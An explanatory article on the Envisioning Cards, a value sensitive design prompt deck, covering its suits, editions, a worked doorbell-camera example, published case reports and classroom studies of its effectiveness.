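# The Envisioning Cards of the Value Sensitive Design Lab

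## What the cards are and how they work

The Envisioning Cards are a deck of prompt cards for people who design technology. Each card pairs a short idea about a technology's wider effects with an activity, usually a few minutes long, in which a designer or team applies that idea to the product they are working on. The Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington published the first deck in 2011, a supplement in 2018 and a second edition in 2024. The Lab says on its page *Toolkits & creative works* that the cards are meant to support "moral and technical imagination" in the design of new technologies.

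### Value sensitive design and the problem behind the deck

The deck grew out of value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began to develop in the 1990s. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define it as a theoretically grounded approach to technology that accounts for human values systematically throughout the design process. They use "value" to mean whatever is important to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics and morality. Typical examples are privacy, trust and autonomy. Designers who follow the approach move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they clarify what a value means and whose interests are at stake. In empirical investigations, they study the people and the setting with social science methods. In technical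 investigations, they examine how a system's features support or hinder a value.

A direct stakeholder is a person or group that uses or interacts with a technology, while an indirect stakeholder is affected by the technology without using it. The survey's example is a simulation of land use and transport for urban planning. A planner who runs the software is a direct stakeholder, a resident who has to live with the resulting transport plan is an indirect one, and a planner who lives in the region is both. Friedman and colleagues also expect designers to "legitimate" their choice of whose values to consider, i.e., to give reasons both for including some groups and for leaving others out.

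The deck addresses effects of technology that designers tend to overlook. *Envisioning Cards* (2022), a blog page on responsible technology design, reproduces the makers' statement from the deck's first website that designers concentrate on the person who buys and uses a product and rarely have time for its long-term and indirect effects. The makers' examples of what designers overlook include the user's family and neighbours, the community once many people own the product, people in other cultures who adapt it to their own needs, and what happens to the product after someone throws it away.

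Research from outside the Lab gives this diagnosis some support. In a preliminary interview study of software professionals, John Grundy of Monash University and his co-authors found that development teams often overlook indirect stakeholders. Their interviews pointed to customer expectations, project constraints, an engineering culture centred on technology, and a lack of practical aids. A deck of cards can help with the lack of practical aids and perhaps a little with the culture, but it seems unlikely to help when a customer will not pay for the extra work. Friedman has described another obstacle, engineers' doubts about their own competence. In Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman recalls engineers objecting that they are technical people, not moral philosophers.

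### The four criteria and the fifth suit

Each suit in the deck is one of four "envisioning criteria": stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Lisa Nathan, Friedman and colleagues proposed the criteria in *Envisioning systemic effects on persons and society throughout interactive system design* (2008), where they argued that designers of interactive systems had few methods for thinking about long-term, emergent and systemic effects. Nathan, Friedman and Shaun Kane, three of the paper's five authors, then made the 2011 deck with John Lin. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), a survey of the field, groups stakeholders and values as the criteria that bring in ethical and societal considerations, and time and pervasiveness as the ones that supply the view of the future.

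With the Stakeholders suit, designers identify who uses the system and who else it affects. Its cards include Direct Stakeholders, Indirect Stakeholders and Changing Hands. Judging by its title, Changing Hands is about products that pass from one holder to another.

The **Time** cards are about what happens after a system launches. Reappropriation covers how people's use of a system changes over the years, and Obsolescence covers what happens once nobody supports it any more. Choosing Not to Use is about people who deliberately avoid a technology and how that affects their daily lives. For The Long Now, designers imagine their system at successive five-year periods and consider how future generations might use it.

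**Values.** The cards in this suit, including Perceptions of a Value and Value Tensions, draw attention to the human values that a system affects. A value tension arises when supporting one value makes it harder to support another, whether between groups or within one person. The 2017 survey gives the example of an older person monitored by video at home, who is content for relatives to know that visitors come, because this keeps the family from worrying, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such tensions as constraints on possible designs, and only rarely as a choice between the values. A system that reported a visit without showing the visitor would satisfy both wishes.

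**Pervasiveness.** Designers imagine that the technology has succeeded and is everywhere. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI governance and engineering, describes this criterion as the challenges that arise when a system spreads across geography, cultures and demographic groups. The suit includes the cards Political Realities and Crossing National Boundaries. Pervasiveness has its own suit because scale can change the character of an effect. Face recognition in one shop is a curiosity, but if every shop in a city used it, people there could not buy bread without being recognised.

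The 2018 supplement added a fifth suit, multi-lifespan. Multi-lifespan design addresses problems and systems that last longer than one human life; the 2017 survey gives recovery from genocide and the regrowth of old forests as examples. *Know-about, know-that, know-how* (Ballard, 2023), a doctoral dissertation by one of the cards' makers, describes several cards in the suit. Future Stakeholders concerns people not yet born, and Long Cycles in Nature concerns the relation between a system and slow natural processes. Pause presents deliberate inaction as a design option. With Material Longevity, designers examine the system's physical materials and how long they last. The suit partly overlaps with the time suit, where The Long Now already deals with future generations.

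### The parts of a card

All the cards share one layout. The front has a title and a photograph that evokes the theme. The photograph on the Indirect Stakeholders card, for instance, shows a house at the foot of several wind turbines. The people in the house may never operate the turbines, but they live with them. On the back, a strip along the top shows the criterion and repeats the title. Below it, the left column explains the card's concept, and the right column gives the design prompt, a short activity in which the user applies the concept.

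According to Ballard, the concept text is usually 40 words or fewer, and this brevity is one of the main difficulties of writing a card because the ideas are often unfamiliar. The prompt then has to turn the idea into a specific action. On the Material Longevity card, and on the original set's Environmental Sustainability card, this action includes describing the materials the system needs. A team with a vague commitment to sustainability therefore has to write down the metals and plastics involved.

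Umbrello and Yoo (2021), writing for engineering educators, say that the activities take 3 to 15 minutes and that designers need little or no training to begin. They also describe the cards' efficacy as tried and tested, but Daisy Yoo helped make the 2018 supplement, so that claim is better read as the makers' confidence than as an independent assessment.

### Choosing cards and putting them to use

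Users can work with only part of the deck. Ballard suggests choosing three to five cards and spending time with those. The methods site Everyday Ethics, on its page *Envisioning Cards*, describes three ways of choosing. A team can draw a card at random, do the activity, and draw another once it has made progress on the issue. It can also choose the cards relevant to the project, display them where everyone can see them, and annotate them as the work goes on. In teaching, students can select a few cards to guide them through a project. A class described in TH Köln's *Design Methodology* combined these methods by having groups shuffle the cards and then take at least one from each colour-coded suit.

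How a team chooses cards probably matters more than it seems. A team that chooses by relevance will tend to pick concerns it already has. For example, a team convinced that its product has a long future may never pick the Obsolescence card. A random draw avoids this but may produce a card that is barely relevant to the project, which wastes time and perhaps goodwill. The Cologne rule is a reasonable compromise because it guarantees breadth while cards are still drawn at random.

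Friedman and colleagues name four uses in their survey, and leave the list open:

- *Ideation*: a team uses a card to generate ideas, or to push an early idea further.
- *Co-design*: people whom the technology will affect take part as designers, and a card gives them a reason to revise what they have made.
- *Heuristic critique*: an analyst goes through a planned or existing system with a few cards as lenses and notes the problems that each one brings up.
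- *Evaluation*: a team judges a design against the concerns on the cards.

The last two overlap. Ballard treats the cards as suitable for any stage of a project and leaves designers free to follow a prompt or adapt it. The VSD Lab's *About VSD* compares the cards to a pencil, a tool for many jobs, and contrasts them with the Lab's Security Cards, which are more narrowly for thinking about threats to computer systems.

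The 2017 survey describes every method of value sensitive design as a skilled performance that an expert will likely carry out differently from a novice. With the cards, the difference could be large because they are so open-ended. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* notes that the cards are inexpensive and take little time, but are hard to scale to large groups of participants or to complex systems.

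### An illustration: a doorbell camera

The following invented case shows how one card can change a design. It applies the theme of Indirect Stakeholders, using the fuller procedure for finding and ranking such groups that Friedman and colleagues recommend in their survey rather than the card's printed prompt.

A company is planning a doorbell with a wide-angle camera. The camera records video and sound whenever something moves in view, sends an alert to the owner's phone, keeps each clip for sixty days, and lets the owner post clips to a neighbourhood forum with one tap. So far the team has worried about whether the owner will get a clear picture at night and quick alerts. Then someone turns over the Indirect Stakeholders card.

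The team first decides who the direct stakeholders are. These include the owner and anyone else in the household with the app. A visitor who presses the button is also a direct stakeholder, because they interact with the device even though they never chose it. A courier who leaves a parcel without ringing is an indirect stakeholder, but becomes a direct one by ringing the bell the next day. The survey encourages designers to argue about such edge cases because doing so often improves the analysis. In this case, the team discovers that the design has treated "user" and "owner" as the same thing.

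Next the team lists as many indirect stakeholders as it can, without judging the suggestions. The list includes the neighbour across the road, whose front door is in the frame, and that neighbour's guests. It also includes couriers, passers-by, children who play on the pavement, and a teenager in the house who does not have the app and whose comings and goings the owner can now check. Other entries are the person in a posted clip whom forum users mistake for a thief, and police officers who ask for footage.

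That is too many groups to design for, so the team ranks them. The survey's rule of thumb is to give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. The team keeps the neighbour, because the camera will log every departure and return for years without the neighbour's consent. It keeps the person mistaken for a thief because the harm is grave, though rare, and passers-by because there are many of them. Couriers also stay, because they visit dozens of such doors a day and an irritated owner can send a clip to their employer. The team sets the police officers aside for now and records why. It leaves the teenager for a separate session, since that problem is about authority within a family and needs other remedies.

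For each remaining group the team names the main harm, matches it to a value and looks for a change in the design.

| Indirect stakeholder | Harm | Value | Change in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour across the road | A record of every coming and going | Privacy | During installation the owner marks the edge of the property, and the camera blacks out whatever lies beyond it |
| Couriers | Recorded conversations; clips that reach an employer | Privacy, fair treatment | Sound recording starts only when someone presses the bell; clips expire after seven days instead of sixty |
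| Passers-by | Recording without notice | Informed consent | Movement on the pavement no longer starts a recording, and a light shows when the camera is on |
| Person mistaken for a thief | A public accusation | Reputation | The one-tap button goes; the owner has to review a clip before posting it, and people shown in it can request its removal |

Buyers will notice that the new design, unlike the old one, will not film a thief who breaks into the owner's car on the street. This is a value tension between the owner's security and the neighbour's privacy, and the card does not resolve it. The team might allow a wider view for a limited period after a reported theft. It might also propose a company rule on requests for footage, published in advance. Such a rule would be a legitimate result of the exercise, because Friedman and colleagues count policies and social norms as part of what designers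 can shape.

So far, everything rests on what the team can imagine about other people. The survey recommends checking such a list against empirical inquiry, which could well change it. Couriers, for example, might care little about sound and welcome the camera as proof of delivery. A card from another suit could also change the result. If every house on the road has the same doorbell, a neighbour who is kept out of one camera's view still walks past the others on the way home. This is a problem of pervasiveness that no single owner's settings can solve.

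### The editions

The 2011 deck had 32 cards in four suits, and the 2018 multi-lifespan supplement had 13. The second edition, *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024), combines both sets under one design and has 42 cards. The makers state that it preserves all the cards, although the earlier sets total 45.

The blank cards probably explain the difference. The original deck invited users to write their own cards, a practice that *Value Cards* (2020), a paper on a different deck for teaching about machine learning, mentions as worth borrowing. The second edition has a single "Create your Own" card, which can be used for any of the five suits or to invent a new one. If it replaced four earlier blank cards, one for each original suit, the total would fall from 45 to 42. Replacing five, one for each current suit, would have left 41. The makers do not give this calculation themselves.

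Other changes are small. All five suits now appear on every card, the photographs are unchanged, and the makers lightly revised the text of some cards. The most substantive revision is to the stakeholder examples, some of which now extend beyond humans to humpback whales, oceans and space. Ballard, who worked with the earlier cards a year before, found that none of the eight stakeholder cards explicitly mentioned non-human stakeholders and that only two cards in the combined set, Long Cycles in Nature and Collect Now, mentioned animals at all. The wider examples match the current wording of the VSD Lab's home page, which refers to stakeholders "human and beyond human".

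The second edition is free to download as PDF files for printing at home or professionally, and the University of Washington Book Store sells a ready-made set for $21. The cards are under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share them unaltered for non-commercial purposes, with credit to the makers. A team can use the blank card to write new cards for itself, but would seem to need permission before circulating a revised version of the deck.

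Friedman, Nathan, Kane and Lin made the original deck, and Daisy Yoo, Nick Logler, Stephanie Ballard and David Hendry joined them for the second edition. Several of them also wrote the papers that describe the cards in use, beginning with one by Friedman and Hendry in 2012. The second edition of Friedman and Hendry's textbook, *Value Sensitive Design* (2026), includes sixteen of the cards, which readers use throughout its practical exercises.

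## Case reports from design projects and workshops

The first account of the cards in design work is *The Envisioning Cards*, a four-page paper that Friedman and Hendry presented at a human-computer interaction conference in 2012, a year after the first deck came out. It covers a co-design project on mobile phones for homeless young people, a professional workshop on persuasion profiling, and a critique of cloud computing. Friedman and colleagues list the same three uses in their 2017 survey, as do Friedman and Hendry in the 2019 edition of their textbook. Both lists are of "foundational studies", so they may not be complete, but it is a little surprising that no newer case had been added by 2019.

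### Mobile phones and the safety of homeless young people

The phone project followed a 2009 study in which Jill Woelfer and David Hendry used three short videos of prototypes to hear stakeholders' views on information systems for homeless young people. One video emphasised respect, another autonomy and the third trust. Two years later, for *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues asked 43 homeless young people, service providers, police officers and community members how homeless young people could use phones to keep safe. Friedman and Hendry use this research in their textbook as an example of how to start a project, because the researchers began with a population and a value and then worked out the implications for phones.

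In *A value sensitive action-reflection model*, Yoo, Huldtgren and colleagues (2013) moved from asking people about phones to having homeless young people, service providers and police officers design one. The participants first made prototypes of a safer phone from paper and clay. They revised these after receiving a value scenario, a short story about a technology in use that shows its effects on people and society, and again after receiving an Envisioning Card.

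The method takes its name from the alternation of making and thinking. According to *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, it draws on reflection-on-action, which means looking back over something one has done in order to do it better. Participants in co-design often struggle to come up with ideas or to step back from the ones they have, and the prompts are meant to help with both. A prototype also makes the reflection more concrete, since participants can respond to a worry about privacy or trust by changing the clay model right away. Rough materials probably help too. In a different project, on security for heart implants, the researchers deliberately kept their mock-ups rough so that patients would see the designs as open to change.

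In this sequence, stakeholders can write the scenario themselves, and it deals with a particular situation, whereas the card comes from the designers and directs attention to broader social concerns that a group absorbed in its prototype may neglect. Friedman and colleagues give an example of the instruction that accompanies a scenario: "revise your current design solution, if needed, to account for the scenario." The words "if needed" let participants leave a design alone. A revision is therefore slightly more informative than one the researchers had demanded, although participants may well feel that they ought to change something in a session run by researchers.

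As an invented example of what a card could do at this point, suppose a group has made a phone with a panic button that sends the owner's location to the police. After reading the Indirect Stakeholders card, a young person might object that the signal also reveals where everyone else in the same doorway is sleeping. The group might then send the alert to a trusted service provider instead.

Ballard reports that the project produced divergent thinking about social and contextual issues that technology designers often ignore. Friedman and colleagues put more emphasis on participation, describing the cards as a support that let people with no design training take an active part and improve a design in rounds. Both claims are about the design process, and both could be true even if the resulting phone made no one safer.

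The card's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the earlier activities. Before participants received the card, they had built a prototype, heard a story and revised their work once. The story raised many of the same issues as the card, since value scenarios also deal with indirect stakeholders, widespread use and the longer term. An idea in the last round might have come from the card, the story or another chance to think. To tell these apart, researchers could give some groups the card before the story and ask others to revise without a prompt.

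Balbir Barn and colleagues propose a rival method, co-design workshops in which designers and stakeholders build features together and the organisers record value concerns as they arise in discussion. Someone working on a feature may notice that it breaches privacy without having read a card about privacy. If that happens often, some of the effect attributed to the cards comes from the conversation around them, which is why the groups without a prompt would be important.

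Police officers have power over young people who live on the street, so a young person might reasonably hesitate to describe in front of an officer how they stay safe at night. The cards cannot remove this difficulty. As general advice to project leaders, Friedman and colleagues recommend arranging participation so that people with less power can contribute at as little risk as possible. In a project like this one, such arrangements may affect what people say more than the choice of prompt does.

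Five people with ties to the Value Sensitive Design Lab wrote the 2013 paper. Friedman, Yoo and Hendry are among the makers of the deck's second edition, Woelfer was a former student, and Alina Huldtgren had been a visiting scholar.

### A workshop on persuasion profiling

A persuasion profile records which kinds of appeal work on a particular person. One customer buys toothpaste because a dentist recommends it, another because the shop has only two tubes left. A shop with profiles of both can sell them the same toothpaste with different arguments. A profile is more versatile than a list of past purchases, because it describes what persuades a person and has little to do with the product. A charity, a lender or a political party could all use it.

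Maurits Kaptein, Dean Eckles and Janet Davis reported in 2011 on a professional workshop where participants used the cards to anticipate the uses, benefits and harms of this technique. Unlike in the phone project, participants had no prototype to revise. They considered the technique in general, before it had become common. Friedman and Hendry cite the work as an example of a tension between control and autonomy. One reading is that a seller who knows which appeal will work gains control over the sale, while the buyer loses some autonomy, particularly if the buyer does not know the profile exists.

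Of the three early uses, this is the closest to what the makers hoped for, because professionals used the cards in a limited amount of time on a technology that could still be influenced. The account of it is also the most independent, since none of its three authors made the deck, although Davis had trained at the Lab.

Such workshops support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. People who give up part of their day to discuss the harms of profiling have probably thought about manipulation before they pick up a card, so a team with a sales target might get much less from the same exercise. And only a follow-up could establish whether any participants later built a profiling system differently or decided against building one.

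### A critique of cloud computing

In the cloud computing case, Friedman and Hendry themselves used the Political Realities, Environmental Sustainability and Crossing National Boundaries cards to examine an existing technology, the rental of storage and computing power on other people's machines. Friedman and colleagues classify this as a heuristic value analysis.

Besides materials, the Environmental Sustainability card covers how a system could benefit the environment. Ballard reports that one concern from the critique was the electricity that cloud computing consumes. Friedman and Hendry argue at the start of their textbook that airy terms such as "the cloud" create an illusion that computing has hardly any physical presence, when it uses server farms and energy and leaves behind discarded electronics. The card suits cloud computing well, because customers who rent computing power never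 see the machines or pay the electricity bill directly.

Repeating the exercise with the Crossing National Boundaries card raises the question of where the data are stored. If a hospital stores its records with a provider abroad, a foreign court might order the provider to hand them over under laws the patients had no vote on. The Political Realities card raises a related problem. If relations between the two governments break down, sanctions could cut the hospital off from its own records. A design team could keep the records, or a second copy of them, in the hospital's own country, but either choice would add to the cost and perhaps to the electricity use discussed under the sustainability card.

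These two cards belong to the Pervasiveness suit, so the selection leans towards problems of scale. That is sensible for cloud computing, but it means the analysts had decided roughly what kind of problem to look for before they read a prompt. They also knew the deck extremely well, so the critique is best read as a demonstration of how much experts can draw from a few cards. A newcomer with the same three cards might find less. The energy demand of data centres was already publicly debated in 2012, so Friedman and Hendry may have known about the issue before the card reminded them of it.

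### The multi-lifespan cards and East Africa

The 2018 supplement was itself a design project. Daisy Yoo, Nick Logler, Stephanie Ballard and Friedman made the cards and published an account of the work in 2022, *Multi-lifespan Envisioning Cards*, subtitled "From design theory to tools for action". The theory is multi-lifespan design, which Friedman and Lisa Nathan began working on in 2007 and proposed as a research programme in 2010.

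Ballard later developed a general model for this kind of translation, with three types of knowledge: know-about (theory), know-that (a commitment that follows from the theory) and know-how (practice). For the card Long Cycles in Nature, the theory is multi-lifespan design, and the commitment is that designers should take account of natural processes much slower than a product cycle. To put that into practice, the makers need an activity that a team can finish in minutes. This last step probably loses the most, because a short exercise has to represent processes such as a forest's recovery over centuries.

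The Lab had already shown that people can think on this scale without the cards. In its Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal project, groups of three or four people imagined how an information system for transitional justice, which deals with mass crimes after a conflict, might be used twenty years later. They drew and wrote their ideas on worksheets. Friedman and Hendry reproduce a drawing of gradual reconciliation that marks the years 2015, 2020 and 2035, and a story in which a survivor of rape takes steps towards healing over twenty years.

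The first date on the drawing is three years before the supplement came out. These groups apparently needed only a direct request to imagine a system two decades ahead, but people discussing justice after genocide have reasons to think in generations that a team working on a phone app lacks. The cards might make more of a difference for the app team, and comparing them with a plain worksheet would be a fair test.

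The Lab's most ambitious claim for the deck also concerns East Africa. Its page about value sensitive design says that people there have used the cards "to aid with designing national health care systems", but gives no country, date, partner or study. The claim is very unlikely to refer to the Rwandan project, which was about justice. The textbook's list of foundational studies includes nothing on health care in the region, and none of the five works recommended for further reading on the deck's own site, *Envisioning Cards*, has a title that suggests this topic.

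The claim may well be true, since a ministry or an aid organisation could have held a planning session with the cards and never published anything about it. But "aid with designing" could describe anything from an afternoon's exercise to a sustained role in national policy, and a reader cannot tell which. Until someone publishes the details, the claim is very weak evidence of the deck's influence.

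### Use inside companies

There is almost no documented use of the Envisioning Cards in industry. None of the published accounts covered here names a company that used the deck on a product. The closest case is the persuasion profiling workshop, which involved professionals but no identified product team.

This gap is notable because industry was an intended audience from the beginning. Friedman and Hendry describe the deck as a way to bring value sensitive design into "industry and educational practice", and their acknowledgements record that the Washington Research Foundation paid for its commercialisation. As examples of who has used its toolkits, the VSD Lab mentions product designers in industry for the separate Security Cards, but the homeless young people and the East African health systems for the Envisioning Cards. One might expect the Lab to include a company example for the Envisioning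 Cards if it had a good one that it was free to publish.

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* recommends the cards to teams that develop AI systems, on the grounds that principles of AI ethics are too high-level for developers to apply directly. This recommendation is not evidence that any such team has used the cards.

The lack of published cases from companies is only weak evidence that they ignore the cards. Companies rarely publish accounts of their internal design meetings, and a team that printed the free PDF would leave no trace. The Lab invites users to write in about how they use the cards, but such messages would probably come mostly from people who liked them. Use in industry could therefore be anywhere from negligible to fairly common.

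### From a prompt to a product

The effects of other methods from the same research group are easier to trace in software. In one project, Friedman and others compared how web browsers handled cookies, the small files that sites store on a user's computer, with a model of informed consent. They built two features to address some of the shortcomings they found and released them as an add-on for the Mozilla browser.

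In a project at a large software organisation, researchers designing a shared store of code and knowledge asked the people who would use it how particular features affected values such as trust. They used a method called value dams and flows, in which designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (the threshold is around 7 to 10 per cent) and then favour the options that many people like. Friedman and colleagues report that the results helped to settle both the system's features and the organisation's policy on its use.

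The three early uses of the Envisioning Cards ended at an earlier stage, with clay prototypes, a discussion of a technique, and a list of concerns about an industry. They show that people with very different backgrounds can work with the cards, and they give some idea of what those people discuss. The results leave open whether the cards caused the ideas or changed any product on sale.

Part of the reason is that teams use the cards early, when a design is still easy to change, and months of decisions about cost, engineering and law follow before the product is finished. Even if a card changed a team's mind, its effect might not be visible in the final product. The phone project at least made such a change possible to detect, because participants made something before they saw the card and revised it afterwards. A company could do the same cheaply by saving each version of a design with the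 team's reasons for changing it, then checking a year later which changes had survived.

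## Studies of the cards in the classroom

Teachers have published more about the Envisioning Cards than companies have, but most of their publications describe assignments rather than results. The main exception is a study Ballard ran in her own class in 2021, in which she counted what students did with a set of newly written cards.

### How courses use the cards

Ballard was lead teaching assistant for the University of Washington's introductory informatics course, and her dissertation reproduces the instructions for a spring 2019 lab. In the lab, groups of students used two decks to outline a value scenario. They began with The Thing from the Future, a deck by Stuart Candy and Jeff Watson for inventing objects from imagined futures. One card specified a type of future and another a "thing". Each group sketched at least three very different inventions that fitted both cards, chose one, named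 it and described how it worked.

The students then turned to the Envisioning Cards. With the Direct Stakeholders card, they listed three to five kinds of user, picked one, and described that person's concerns, one benefit and one harm of the invention, and how the invention produced each. With the Indirect Stakeholders card, they did the same for a person affected indirectly. For Widespread Use, they imagined that several decades had passed and noted three benefits and three possible breakdowns of mass adoption. Last, they chose any card from the time or multi-lifespan suits and followed its prompt. After the lab, the students wrote up the scenario, with one paragraph describing the invention and one based on each of the four card exercises.

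The assignment is a sensible way to introduce beginners to the deck because nobody can skip the uncomfortable parts. But the finished scenarios are poor evidence of what the cards do, because students were required to include a harm to an indirect stakeholder. Every complete scenario would contain one, whether or not the students would have thought of it themselves.

At TH Köln, a teacher used the cards near the end of a project, after two teams had spent a semester on the same design problem and had each arrived at a solution. The teacher rearranged the teams into three groups, each with members of both, and had every group apply cards from all four suits to the problem. Each group then drew its revised solution as a "value sketch", a picture meant to convey the values in a design without words. The groups were instructed to present their sketches without explaining them, which they found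 hard to do.

Afterwards the participants said that the cards had made them more confident that they had considered the relevant dimensions of the problem, and had fuelled the discussion, which helped them consolidate their solution. The regrouping could account for much of this, because every group included people who had solved the same problem differently and would have had plenty to discuss without the cards. Greater confidence is also ambiguous, since a group that has looked at four or five cards may feel that it has covered the problem when it has missed the most important issue.

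Other teachers have adapted the cards to their own subjects. Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, suggest trying them on the Augmented Window, an installation from earlier research that showed live video of a public plaza to office workers without a view. With the Choosing Not to Use card, students could ask who can opt out, since the camera films everyone who crosses the plaza. MOVA's *Envisioning future scenarios with more-than-human actors* is a three-hour lesson plan, based on the cards, in which students write scenarios that include non-human actors, then consider whether to change their designs. In Lane Community College's *AI Literacy Practice in Freshman Writing Class*, a teacher describes using the ideas of stakeholders and time to get first-year students to discuss how AI models will affect later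 generations.

None of these three accounts measures what students learned. Gammon and colleagues state that the cards can produce more directed and purposeful brainstorming about ethics than other ideation techniques, but they cite no comparison. Umbrello and Yoo cite no study for their claim of efficacy either. Such learning is hard to assess. Gammon and colleagues point out that a test of theoretical knowledge may not show whether students can work values into a design. They propose giving students a case, having them write a value scenario about it, and asking how they would reduce the harms it raises.

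### Eight new cards and a class on time

In the winter quarter of 2021, Ballard taught an upper-level elective on time and design to 35 undergraduates. She wanted to find out whether novice designers could use her model for turning theory into design practice. For this work she had written eight new Envisioning Cards to fill gaps she saw in the deck's treatment of materials and time. Each card condenses an idea from a published work. When she got stuck on the wording, she applied every draft to two very different products, an Amazon Alexa and a mechanical pencil, and revised the prompts that were unclear.

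- *Foregrounding Materiality*: list the system's materials and make them more noticeable to a direct stakeholder.
- *Do Less*: consider refusal as a response to the pressure to optimise everything.
- *Actual Cost of Materiality*: take into account what it costs to dispose of the system, based on a rough price for landfill space.
- *Temporal Reflexivity*: consider how a design could change the shared schedules and rhythms by which people live.
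- *Maintenance & Repair*: work out how the system might break down and who would have to repair it.
- *Temporal Justice*: ask whose time goes into the system and how the system could make people's experience of time more equal.
- *Non-human Stakeholders*: name three to five of them and describe how they are related.
- *Impermanence*: accept that the system will end, and design the ending.

The cards were the subject of one online class of an hour and fifty minutes. Each randomly assigned group of students chose an existing internet-connected device and redesigned it to break down sooner, then redesigned it again to be more environmentally friendly. The group then picked two of the eight cards and applied them to the device. Each student also wrote a reflection of one or two paragraphs. Ballard analysed the work of ten groups and the reflections of 29 students.

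### What the students did with the cards

Ballard read through this material several times, picked out 54 excerpts and put each into one of four categories. She reports the results as percentages, which can be converted to numbers of excerpts.

| Category | What counted | Share | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing with theory | A relevant change to the device after the group took up the card | 33.3% | 18 |
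| Thinking with theory | Notes or reflections that fitted the card but led to no change | 40.7% | 22 |
| Talking with theory | A report that the group had discussed the card's idea | 5.6% | 3 |
| Misunderstanding | A misreading or misapplication of the card's idea | 20.4% | 11 |

The group that applied Impermanence to the Furbo, a pet-treat dispenser, decided that the device should be compostable. Ballard counts this as designing with theory whether or not anyone could build it. Another group applied Maintenance & Repair to a Google Home and added a feature that detects damage and tells the owner how to get help. Both ideas fit their cards well, but they are also close to the exercises that came just before. Making a device greener already gets students thinking about what happens to it as waste, and designing a device to fail already gets them thinking about repair.

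In one example of thinking with theory, a group working on smart light bulbs with the Non-human Stakeholders card listed insects and other animals that radio waves from Wi-Fi and Bluetooth might affect, but did not change the bulbs' design. The coding required only that the note be relevant, not that the waves actually affect insects. In an example of talking with theory, a student wrote that the group had made no changes but had discussed how non-human stakeholders and temporal justice could be involved in the design. Ballard thinks there was probably much more conversation of this kind than the written record contains.

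The clearest misunderstanding involved Do Less. A group using this card concentrated on how smart locks could optimise time around the home, which is close to the opposite of the card's point. Ballard attributes errors like this mainly to students' inexperience with the theory. The card draws on Jenny Odell's writing about refusal, which was not among the course readings, so the group may have had little to go on beyond the card itself. Impermanence draws on the work of the Buddhist teacher Pema Chödrön, which the students had not read either, yet the pet-treat group came up with a relevant change. Do Less may simply be a harder card, because it uses a design exercise to question the urge to be productive.

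The percentages in the table are shares of excerpts, and one group could supply several, so the table does not show that four-fifths of the students used the cards successfully. Ballard also counted the errors by group. The eleven misunderstandings came from only two or three of the ten groups, and one group accounted for at least four of them. She gives no such count for the eighteen design changes, which might have come from nearly every group or from only a few. The total also depends on which passages she considered worth extracting.

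A second coder classified 54% of the excerpts, about 29 of them, to check whether someone else would sort them in the same way. Ballard reports the result as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. The value here was 0.687, which Ballard describes as substantial agreement. If both coders used the four categories in the proportions shown in the table, they would agree by chance on about 32% of excerpts, and a kappa of 0.687 would correspond to actual agreement on about 79%, leaving about six disagreements among the 29 excerpts. This is respectable for such loosely defined categories, but with so few excerpts the exact percentages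 are not very reliable. Kappa also doesn't test how the excerpts were selected, since the second coder classified passages that Ballard had already chosen.

### How far the results reach

The study gives a fairly good answer to Ballard's question. Students with little experience could take an unfamiliar idea from one of her cards and do something relevant with it, at least much of the time. The implications for the published deck are less certain, because the exercise used none of its cards. Misunderstandings might be rarer with a card such as Direct Stakeholders, whose idea is simpler than refusal or temporal justice. But they might be more common among people who had not signed up for a course on time and design, whose reading list included the works behind five of the eight new cards.

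The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. By the time they chose their cards, the students had redesigned the same device twice, and most groups would probably have found something to change on a third attempt without a card. Since Ballard had assigned students to groups at random, she could have given five groups the cards and simply asked the other five to improve the device again. Raters who did not know which groups had the cards could then have judged the results.

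The share of excerpts coded as designing with theory was higher in two later classes of the same course. It was 52.8% in the class where students adapted the journey map, a diagram of the steps a person goes through when using a product, and 54.5% in the class where they adapted a design method of their choice. These classes are not a fair comparison for the cards, because the students were now changing methods as well as devices and had several more weeks of practice. The difference therefore does not mean that the cards held anyone back.

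Ballard, one of the deck's makers, wrote the new cards, taught the course, selected the excerpts and did the main coding. Students could opt out of the study, she did not visit the online breakout rooms unless a group asked her to, and she read none of the work until she had submitted the final grades. These precautions reduce the risk that she steered the results during the class. They do less about the students' incentive to tell their instructor that the exercise was worthwhile, since the reflections were coursework.

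She acknowledges several of these limits. The students were few, all came from one section of one course, and may not be typical of novice designers. Teaching remotely during the pandemic added further limitations, and work done in under two hours often lacks the depth expected in industry. She calls the results early evidence and does not intend them to generalise beyond this case. She says it is too early to tell whether the misunderstandings come from a flaw in her model or from ordinary variation among students, and she leaves open how experienced designers would fare.

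### Comparisons and newer work

No published study appears to compare people working with the Envisioning Cards and people working without them, and no classroom study of the published deck seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a descendant of the deck on professionals. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* describes a toolkit for designers at the earliest stage of an AI product. It includes 24 cards on values and harms, a library of AI capabilities, and a map for laying out tensions between values. The researchers credit the Envisioning Cards as a foundation. Unlike those cards, their toolkit has designers set a value directly against a harm, in the context of a particular AI capability, so that a trade-off is harder to explain away.

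The researchers surveyed 30 designers about the first version of the toolkit, a website, and then watched and interviewed 12 designers using a revised version. Participants found the toolkit clear and valuable, and the researchers conclude that encountering possible harms early changed how designers framed the problem. Here, too, all the participants had the toolkit, so there was no comparison group.

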